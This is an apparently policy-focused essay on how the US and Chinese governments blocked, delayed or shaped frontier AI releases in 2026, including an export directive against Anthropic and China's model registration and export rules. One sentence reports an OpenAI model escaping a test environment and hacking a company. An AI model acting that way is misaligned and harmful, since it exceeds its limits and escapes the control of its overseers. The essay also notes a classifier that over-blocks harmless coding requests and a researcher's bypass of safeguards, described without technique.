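The summer's events began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organizations in April. In response, the White House drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, but abruptly postponed the event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. An early version of the order gave the government 90 days to review a new model, but the version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30, reportedly after industry lobbying.

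The order, which the government published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
2. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
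3. Developers and officials choose together which trusted partners get early access.

The 30 days run until the release to partners, so the public may wait longer, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

Trump's order also said that nothing in one of its sections authorized a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. This meant only that officials could not base a licensing requirement on that section, though companies could easily read it as a promise not to block releases. Another clause preserved the powers that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

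### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Government testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

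On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

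The export-control directive required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had closed both models to everyone.

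Americans lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that people typically sign up for such services with an email address and a form that does not ask about citizenship. Software can also disguise a user's location, and an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. An order about foreigners therefore led to the worldwide shutdown that officials had asked for earlier that afternoon.

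Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily.

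On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. In a letter quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these partners. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick described the intervening work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

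Anthropic made concessions in return. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

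### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners approved by the government. That was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

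OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default but was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. Altman had told employees he hoped the delay would last a couple of weeks, and it lasted about that long.

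An official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 3, just after the order's deadline, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Technology companies discussed it at the White House the next day. The plan would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). According to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), open-source developers had mostly not seen the document by early September, while the largest companies had. A company that knows the criteria can plan its releases around them, so the secrecy favors the largest companies, which the framework is supposed to restrain.

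The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

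### Is using a model an export?

The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter. BIS normally restricts a technology by issuing a public rule, but such a letter lets it privately notify one company that a certain kind of export requires a license, effective immediately. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter was as broad as the one to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

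Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first covers exports for military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. But his letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

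The bigger legal question is whether using a hosted model involves any export. A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and the user sends it a prompt and receives a reply. Under the regulations, a company exports technology when it sends that technology abroad. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export."

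Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed argument that neither rule fits. Users never receive the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make giving access to a model one.

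In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a narrower theory: some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking those answers. To justify closing the whole model to foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably stop such answers, which the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The members who voted for it presumably thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

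A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. The legal doubts did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic had to decide within hours, under threat of criminal penalties. In an emergency, a government can therefore get what it wants with a weak legal argument if the company cannot wait for a judge.

### Disagreements about the shutdown

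Rozenshtein thinks the government has great power but lacks rules for using it. He finds the directive's legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, but objects that officials acted without published standards, on disputed facts and amid personal conflicts. He wants Congress to set standards and a process for any such intervention. Anthropic takes a similar position. Days before the directive, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks in light of outside assessment, with protections against favoritism. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that a later administration could easily undo any fix made by executive action alone.

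The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the president now decides when companies may release frontier models and who gets them early. This is de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval before release although no law requires it. The Center worries that a president could give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

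Critics on the right used similar language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June 2 order an involuntary approval regime presented as voluntary, and the R Street Institute said the directive was the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that the order continued the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. It is harder to know whether the term describes a lasting system, because that depends partly on a framework the public cannot read.

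Defenders of the action say that Anthropic left officials little choice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other public models did not reach the level of Mythos, which would explain why Commerce restricted only one company. A good argument for caution is that nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid, whereas a company can reopen a model after two weeks.

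The facts that later emerged mostly favor Anthropic. When Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code that exploited a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. The suspicion that officials acted only out of hostility to Anthropic now looks weaker, because they asked OpenAI for restrictions two weeks later, although this was a request and Anthropic had received an order.

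### Who raised the alarm

The government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet it acted on a warning from Amazon. Accounts that a rival's researcher raised the alarm are roughly right. Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to officials, according to Reddie. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. Its motives are unclear, though it may have worried about the many systems it hosts for customers. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

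This weakens the claim that the state is in command. If officials learn about dangers mainly from companies, companies have some influence over when the government uses its power and against whom. A less scrupulous competitor could report a minor flaw in a rival's model shortly after launch and hope for a similar result. Officials could guard against this by checking such reports independently, but on June 12 they issued an order within about a day of the first call.

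### Stopping a release and choosing what to build

The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic kept its model and resumed selling it worldwide, and the government got a stricter classifier and promises of cooperation. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this cooperation extended work Anthropic was already doing, so not all of it resulted from the directive.

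The episode shows that the government has strong power to block releases but only a little power to direct what companies build. Officials influenced one safeguard and, in OpenAI's case, who could use the model first. They did not choose what either model was trained to do, and there is no evidence that they slowed the training of the next one. Chatham House similarly argues that restrictions just before release do not control or slow frontier development. A government that repeatedly blocked releases could eventually change what companies build, because a model they cannot sell is a poor investment. Two delays of two or three weeks are probably too short to have that effect.

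The power also covers only models that a company hosts. BIS cannot use a letter to recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in a joint assessment by British and American government testers, K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. BIS could have used a letter to keep Americans from exporting such a model, but not to keep a Chinese company from releasing one.

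Using the power also strains relations with allies. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown showed the danger of relying too much on certain models (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the administration could ignore this for now, since no other country came close to the United States in data centers and chips. A long ban would be harder to sustain at home, because the NSA reportedly uses Mythos in its own cyber operations.

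### The threat after the shutdown

Supporters of the government-led view can fairly answer the point about duration by arguing that companies may comply in advance if they fear another shutdown. The June directive made that fear reasonable. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" afterward. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls, so the threat remains, at least for Anthropic. If labs now delay or redesign models to avoid another letter, the government has more power than its 18 days of controls would suggest.

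OpenAI's behavior fits this account. Two weeks after a competitor lost its best product overnight, OpenAI accepted a request that had no legal force, while saying it disliked the arrangement. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But according to Axios's source, OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before the directive. It might have agreed to a short preview anyway, to keep good relations or because it shared some of the security concerns. The threat probably made a refusal less likely, though we can't tell from one case by how much.

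Some members of Congress apparently doubt that the existing powers are enough. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked a technology company, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). An export letter could not have prevented that incident, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

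## The case that the Communist Party directs China's AI companies

China's large AI companies almost never sue the government, fund campaigns against politicians or publicly dispute government orders, as American AI companies do. People who think the Communist Party directs China's companies point to their lack of recourse when officials turn against them. An American lab can hope for help from a judge, Congress or a state governor. In China, the Party stands above the courts, the legislature, the regulators, the biggest banks and the press, so a company that loses a dispute with one of them has no independent institution to turn to.

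Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, takes this argument furthest. He thinks Chinese companies are "no longer private in any meaningful sense". He argues that Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, wants to keep private capital but use it for goals the Party chooses, including defense, surveillance, propaganda and technological self-reliance. Johnson considers the Party's internal disciplinary commission its main means of control. The commission investigates party members, who include many executives, for corruption and disloyalty. Johnson relies heavily on party speeches and documents, which are better evidence of what leaders want than of what companies do.

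### The crackdown of 2020 and 2021

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest stock offering in history. The authorities halted the listing ten days after the speech, two days before trading was due to start. Ma disappeared from public view for three months. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platform.

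The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although the CAC, the internet regulator, had reportedly suggested that it wait. Two days later the CAC announced a security review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The following year Didi left the New York exchange, and the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion.

These cases are good evidence of power because the companies clearly wanted something else, yet gave way at enormous cost without a public fight. Johnson dates the reported start of Alibaba's antitrust investigation to July 2020 and new rules for financial companies to September, both before Ma gave the speech for which Beijing is popularly said to have punished him, so the speech is not the whole explanation.

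Officials also had leverage that required no new law. Many Chinese technology companies raise money abroad through a "variable interest entity", a set of contracts that gets around China's limits on foreign ownership. Johnson calls these structures legal fictions that the Party tolerates as long as they suit it. A company that depends on this tolerance has a reason to keep officials content even when it breaks no rules.

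### Party committees

A party committee is a Communist Party organization inside a company. The Party's constitution requires a unit wherever three or more members work, and company law requires employers to accommodate the unit's activities. A large company can have hundreds of smaller units, often called cells. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) reports that Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 members by 2018. The cells teach party doctrine to staff, check that the company follows regulations and monitor members' loyalty. Some also help the company obtain state capital or try to influence its executives.

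Von Carnap gives a figure of 1.6 million of these cells in private companies in 2023, with a coverage rate above 90 percent. But the Party's published statistics for that year show about 1.6 million party organizations in enterprises of every kind, including state-owned ones, so the number in private companies must be lower. The Party's statistics for 2017 put coverage among private companies at 73 percent, or about 1.88 million companies, some of which probably shared a cell. Those figures imply that China had only 2.6 million private companies, when it had more than 27 million, so the Party evidently left out most small ones. Nearly all large technology companies probably do have cells, as von Carnap's experts estimate.

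The number of Party cells does not show how much they decide. State-owned companies must bring major decisions to their Party committee before the board votes, but no such general rule applies to private companies. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, the Party committee's secretary also served as editor-in-chief and so had management authority over content.

ByteDance also gave way publicly in April 2018, after regulators shut down its popular joke app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, published a letter of self-criticism pledging loyalty to socialist values, and the company promised to hire thousands more content reviewers. ByteDance would certainly have preferred to keep the app, but the visible pressure came from regulators, and the party committee's part in the company's response is unknown. A party committee is a base of power in Dahl's sense, but outsiders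 rarely see one overrule a private company's managers.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often about 1 percent, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. Xi encouraged their use in 2013, and in 2017 the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt them. A state fund typically buys the stake in a subsidiary that runs the company's Chinese media business, then appoints a director. The company's charter sets out what that director can vote on.

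*China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by Sayari, a company that sells corporate data, traces several of these stakes through Chinese business records. In April 2021 a fund partly owned by the CAC bought 1 percent of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a ByteDance subsidiary. Wu Shugang, a former CAC employee, became a director. The charter gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay.

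A CAC fund took 1 percent of Alibaba's subsidiary Guangzhou Antler in January 2023, to tighten control over content on the video service Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary's new director has the same name as a mid-level CAC official, which suggests but doesn't prove that they are the same person. Subsidiaries of Tencent, Weibo and the video company Kuaishou have sold similar stakes. The rights that come with these stakes probably differ between companies, since Kuaishou said its state shareholder had no veto over its business.

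None of these companies publicly opposed the purchases. Some may have thought the deal worthwhile, since a golden share can help a company get a media license, as von Carnap notes. The stakes concern news and video far more than AI. ByteDance and Alibaba are both leading model developers, but there is no publicly known case of a golden-share director changing or stopping a model. A say over strategy and senior appointments would give such a director the means to do so.

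### Registration and testing by the CAC

The CAC has its most direct authority over AI through rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which includes practically any chatbot, needs to register before launch. Registration has three main steps:

1. The developer tests its own model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and leaks of personal data. At least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list of permitted ones.
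2. The developer submits the results, along with information about the model and its training data, to the CAC's local office.
3. Officials put their own questions to the model, and the CAC decides whether to register it.

Because the rules limit how many permitted questions a model may refuse, a developer can't pass by building one that avoids politics altogether. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and that many of the questions concerned political topics and Xi. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

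Companies wanted to launch sooner. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could open it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first approvals arrived. The tests also give the CAC some power to direct companies, because developers have to train their models, or add filters, to handle political subjects in the required way. The tests have much less effect on how well a model writes code or solves mathematical problems. The rules exempt research, internal use and services offered only to users abroad.

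Officials can also summon a company for a formal "interview", in which they tell it to correct something or face a penalty. By von Carnap's count, the CAC and other regulators held 8,608 of these interviews in 2022 and 11,159 in 2024. These figures cover internet companies of all kinds, and a short warning about a news site and a meeting about a frontier model each count as one interview.

### Exit restrictions

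China has long required executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics to get permission before traveling abroad. In 2026 the authorities extended this requirement to AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* reports that officials choose people for their strategic value rather than their seniority or employer, so a young researcher may need permission when a vice president does not.

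In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission to travel too, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list to grow. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, adds that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. New State Council rules, which had taken effect on September 15, let officials stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

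A relative who stays in China gives an executive a strong reason to return, which is probably why officials included families. The restrictions show a great deal of power over individuals, some of whom presumably wanted to travel freely. They are weaker evidence of power over companies, because no company has said it objects. An employer may even benefit if foreign competitors find it harder to hire its best researchers. But it may lose in the long run, since ambitious engineers could leave China early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

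### Manus

Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, became known in 2025 for an AI agent that carried out tasks such as research and travel planning. It moved its headquarters to Singapore, and at the end of the year Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

This case shows the party-state's power more clearly than the other AI cases do. Buyer and seller had both agreed to the deal, so there is no doubt that they wanted it. The order also applied to an American buyer and to a company that had already left China. Beijing's leverage probably came from what was still within its reach, such as the founders' Chinese citizenship and the billions of dollars a year that Meta earns from Chinese advertisers.

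Officials then made similar deals harder. In early June they issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export law. Founders and investors who plan to move a Chinese startup to Singapore and sell it to an American company now have to expect that Beijing may stop the sale.

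### The meetings about foreign access

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cited three people familiar with the talks. The talks covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offenses and restricting who could fund AI startups.

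Two of the sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and feared that the US government might use it against China. The companies did not answer questions about the meetings, so outsiders don't know whether they objected. They had commercial reasons to object, because Chinese labs had been gaining foreign users with cheap, downloadable models.

### The October export controls

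On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalog of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, officials added recommendation algorithms to the catalog, which gave Beijing a say over any deal that included the app's algorithm.

The proposal would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of national data. It would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or central government work, and of technology that lets AI write and alter malicious software. Other models would need a license if they had used more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or had abilities among the top ten in the world, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China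 AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters.

The exemptions are large. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). Because the model would stay on the Chinese company's servers, Chinese officials would treat remote use as a service, not an export of technology. Critics of the American directive against Anthropic said US law already treated remote use this way. Open releases would qualify for automatic licenses, and technology that is already public would not be controlled at all.

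The ministry's spokesperson said officials had consulted major companies beforehand, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster CCTV. The companies' requests are not public. The draft is milder than some of the ideas from the summer and leaves open the companies' main ways of reaching foreign users, so it is hard to call it a defeat for them. The companies may have persuaded officials, or officials may never have wanted a broad ban, since foreign dependence on Chinese models also serves the Party's goals.

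### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, but one part took effect immediately. From October 16, exporters had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. They also had to register if a foreign entity was going to take over the technology's Chinese owner, which would cover some deals like the sale of Manus.

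On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. A Reuters story, published by AsiaOne as *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), described this as state approval for global use. In the weaker Chinese wording, reprinted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the two companies had completed the registration formalities and gone ahead with open release and licensing abroad. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology falls under the rule, so registering is closer to notifying the government than to getting its permission.

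DeepSeek's models were already available around the world, so it could continue as before. Neither company answered requests for comment. Their quick registration shows that they comply with a simple rule, as most American companies would, but the rule had not yet stopped either of them from doing anything it is known to have wanted to do. A refusal to license a model like Kimi K3 would be a much better test of their compliance.

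### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The regulator had called in the heads of several leading labs but focused on these two. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, traces the inquiry to a 154-page report by Anthropic on misuse of its models.

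Anthropic said that competitors had been taking users' conversations with their models and uploading them to Claude. It counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some contained names, email addresses and confidential company information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was reportedly concerned that the labs had exposed sensitive data to a foreign model.

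If Anthropic's account is right, the two labs did something their regulator did not want, presumably because Claude's answers helped improve their own models. The inquiry would be evidence of the regulator's power if the CAC made them stop or punished them, but no outcome has become public. The episode counts somewhat against the party-led view, because the labs apparently sent tens of millions of requests abroad before the regulator acted, and it acted on information from an American company. The Chinese authorities evidently do not learn everything that happens inside a lab from party cells and compulsory testing. Officials in Washington had similarly relied on Amazon's warning about Fable.

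### Orders and expectations

The main objection to the party-led view is that most of these cases show only a power to block. Officials stopped a stock offering and a foreign takeover, delayed chatbots, and kept researchers from traveling without permission. With the partial exception of political content, none of the cases shows officials deciding what a lab would build, including a model's size, its main abilities or the research behind it. The US government also stopped releases in 2026 without directing research, so the power to block would not by itself make China very different from the United States.

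Defenders of the view reply that a party that controls careers, credit and national goals seldom needs to give orders. Local officials advance partly by delivering what the central government wants, so they offer land, subsidies and contracts to companies that help them do it. State-owned banks dominate lending. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, so developers can see where demand and official support will be. A founder who remembers what happened to Ma can follow these signals without direct orders.

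There is good evidence that this happens outside AI. In August 2021, in the middle of the crackdown, Xi called for "common prosperity", meaning a narrower gap between rich and poor. Within days Tencent doubled its fund for social programs to 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), and two weeks later Alibaba promised the same amount. No published order required either pledge. By Dahl's revised measure, which is based on how behavior changes with the stronger side's preferences, the Party had a lot of power over these companies. It was also directing power, because the money went to purposes the Party had chosen.

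The evidence from frontier AI is weaker. The government announced a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Chinese companies rushed to build chatbots only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the country's top AI talent emerged after that, mostly at private companies, according to Bloomberg. The timing suggests that ChatGPT shaped these companies' research agenda more than the Party's plan did. Since then, the companies and the Party have both wanted stronger models and wider use of them, so the companies' cooperation could come from fear, ambition or both. A lab that gave up a promising line of research because the Party's priorities had changed would be much stronger evidence for the party-led view than another blocked sale.

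## The case that China's AI companies steer more than they seem to

People who think China's AI companies have a lot of influence argue that private founders choose the research and officials support whatever has already succeeded. They see the same sequence in the history of Stone, China's first private computer company, which Wan Runnan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded with several others in 1984. Stone quickly overtook state-led projects that had been trying to build software for typing Chinese characters, and sold its products to government ministries and state-owned companies, according to Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026). China's AI companies also bargain over the rules, mostly out of public view, so outsiders may mistake their public deference for obedience.

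On this view, companies hold most of the power to direct AI, even if the party-state has nearly unlimited power to block them. The Party can still ruin any founder. Wan, for example, had to flee the country after supporting the student protests of 1989.

### Who owns the start-ups

Five start-ups lead independent work on frontier models in China. In August 2026, WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese corporate records, traced the start-ups' shareholders, following each fund and partnership back to its ultimate owners (*Built and Owned*, 2026).

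| Company | Founders' position | State holdings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread over 18 government bodies |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie holds 22.7% of the shares but controls the company through extra voting rights | None reported |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Eight shareholders acting together control 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
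| StepFun | Unclear since a restructuring in April 2026 | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; size unknown |

Much of the outside money comes from larger private companies. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both develop competing models.

The size of the state's holding in a company is a poor guide to its influence over that company. None of the 18 government bodies behind Moonshot is among its 13 direct shareholders. The largest of these bodies, the national pension fund, has 7.4 percent and probably cares more about returns than about Moonshot's research. The state's stake in DeepSeek is tiny, but on the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round, the national AI fund is the only outside investor with a vote. Tencent and the other commercial investors accepted non-voting stakes that they cannot sell for five years. DeepSeek's founder,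 Liang Wenfeng, can easily outvote the fund, so the vote may mainly help the fund stay informed.

The percentages mostly describe the companies' mainland businesses, some of which belong to a larger group with a parent company abroad. They are good evidence that investors cannot replace most of these founders or tell them what to research, but they are little help in judging whether a founder could refuse a regulator. Officials stopped Ant Group's share sale, for example, even though Jack Ma controlled the company.

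### A lab that came from a hedge fund

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares using computer models. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) reports that High-Flyer invested 200 million yuan in computing in 2019 and 1 billion yuan in 2021, and collected about 10,000 advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale. In April 2023 the fund announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. DeepSeek became a separate company that year, and High-Flyer funded its research with trading profits. No known state plan led to DeepSeek's creation or determined what it worked on.

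Official attention came after DeepSeek had proved itself. In January 2025 Liang joined a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. State media praised the company, and in February Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. The attention also brought constraints, including the travel restrictions on DeepSeek's staff.

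Officials also influenced technical decisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but failed repeatedly, which delayed the model's release. Officials could evidently get DeepSeek to try something expensive, but the company then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

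### Fragmented authoritarianism

This view draws on the theory of "fragmented authoritarianism". The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg introduced the idea in a 1988 study of Chinese energy policy, as Brødsgaard recounts in *Fragmented authoritarianism*. In Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992), Lieberthal summarized the theory as holding that authority below the very top of the system is "fragmented and disjointed".

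Ministries and provinces in China have formal ranks, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. A large project often needs several of them to agree. Each has its own goals and, after the budget reforms that began in the 1970s, often its own money. They therefore bargain, which Lieberthal defined as negotiating over resources when each side can in effect veto the other. A company can use these divisions. If the internet regulator wants strict controls and the industry ministry wants growth, the company can complain to the industry ministry. It can also look for a city willing to fund work that Beijing has not yet decided to support.

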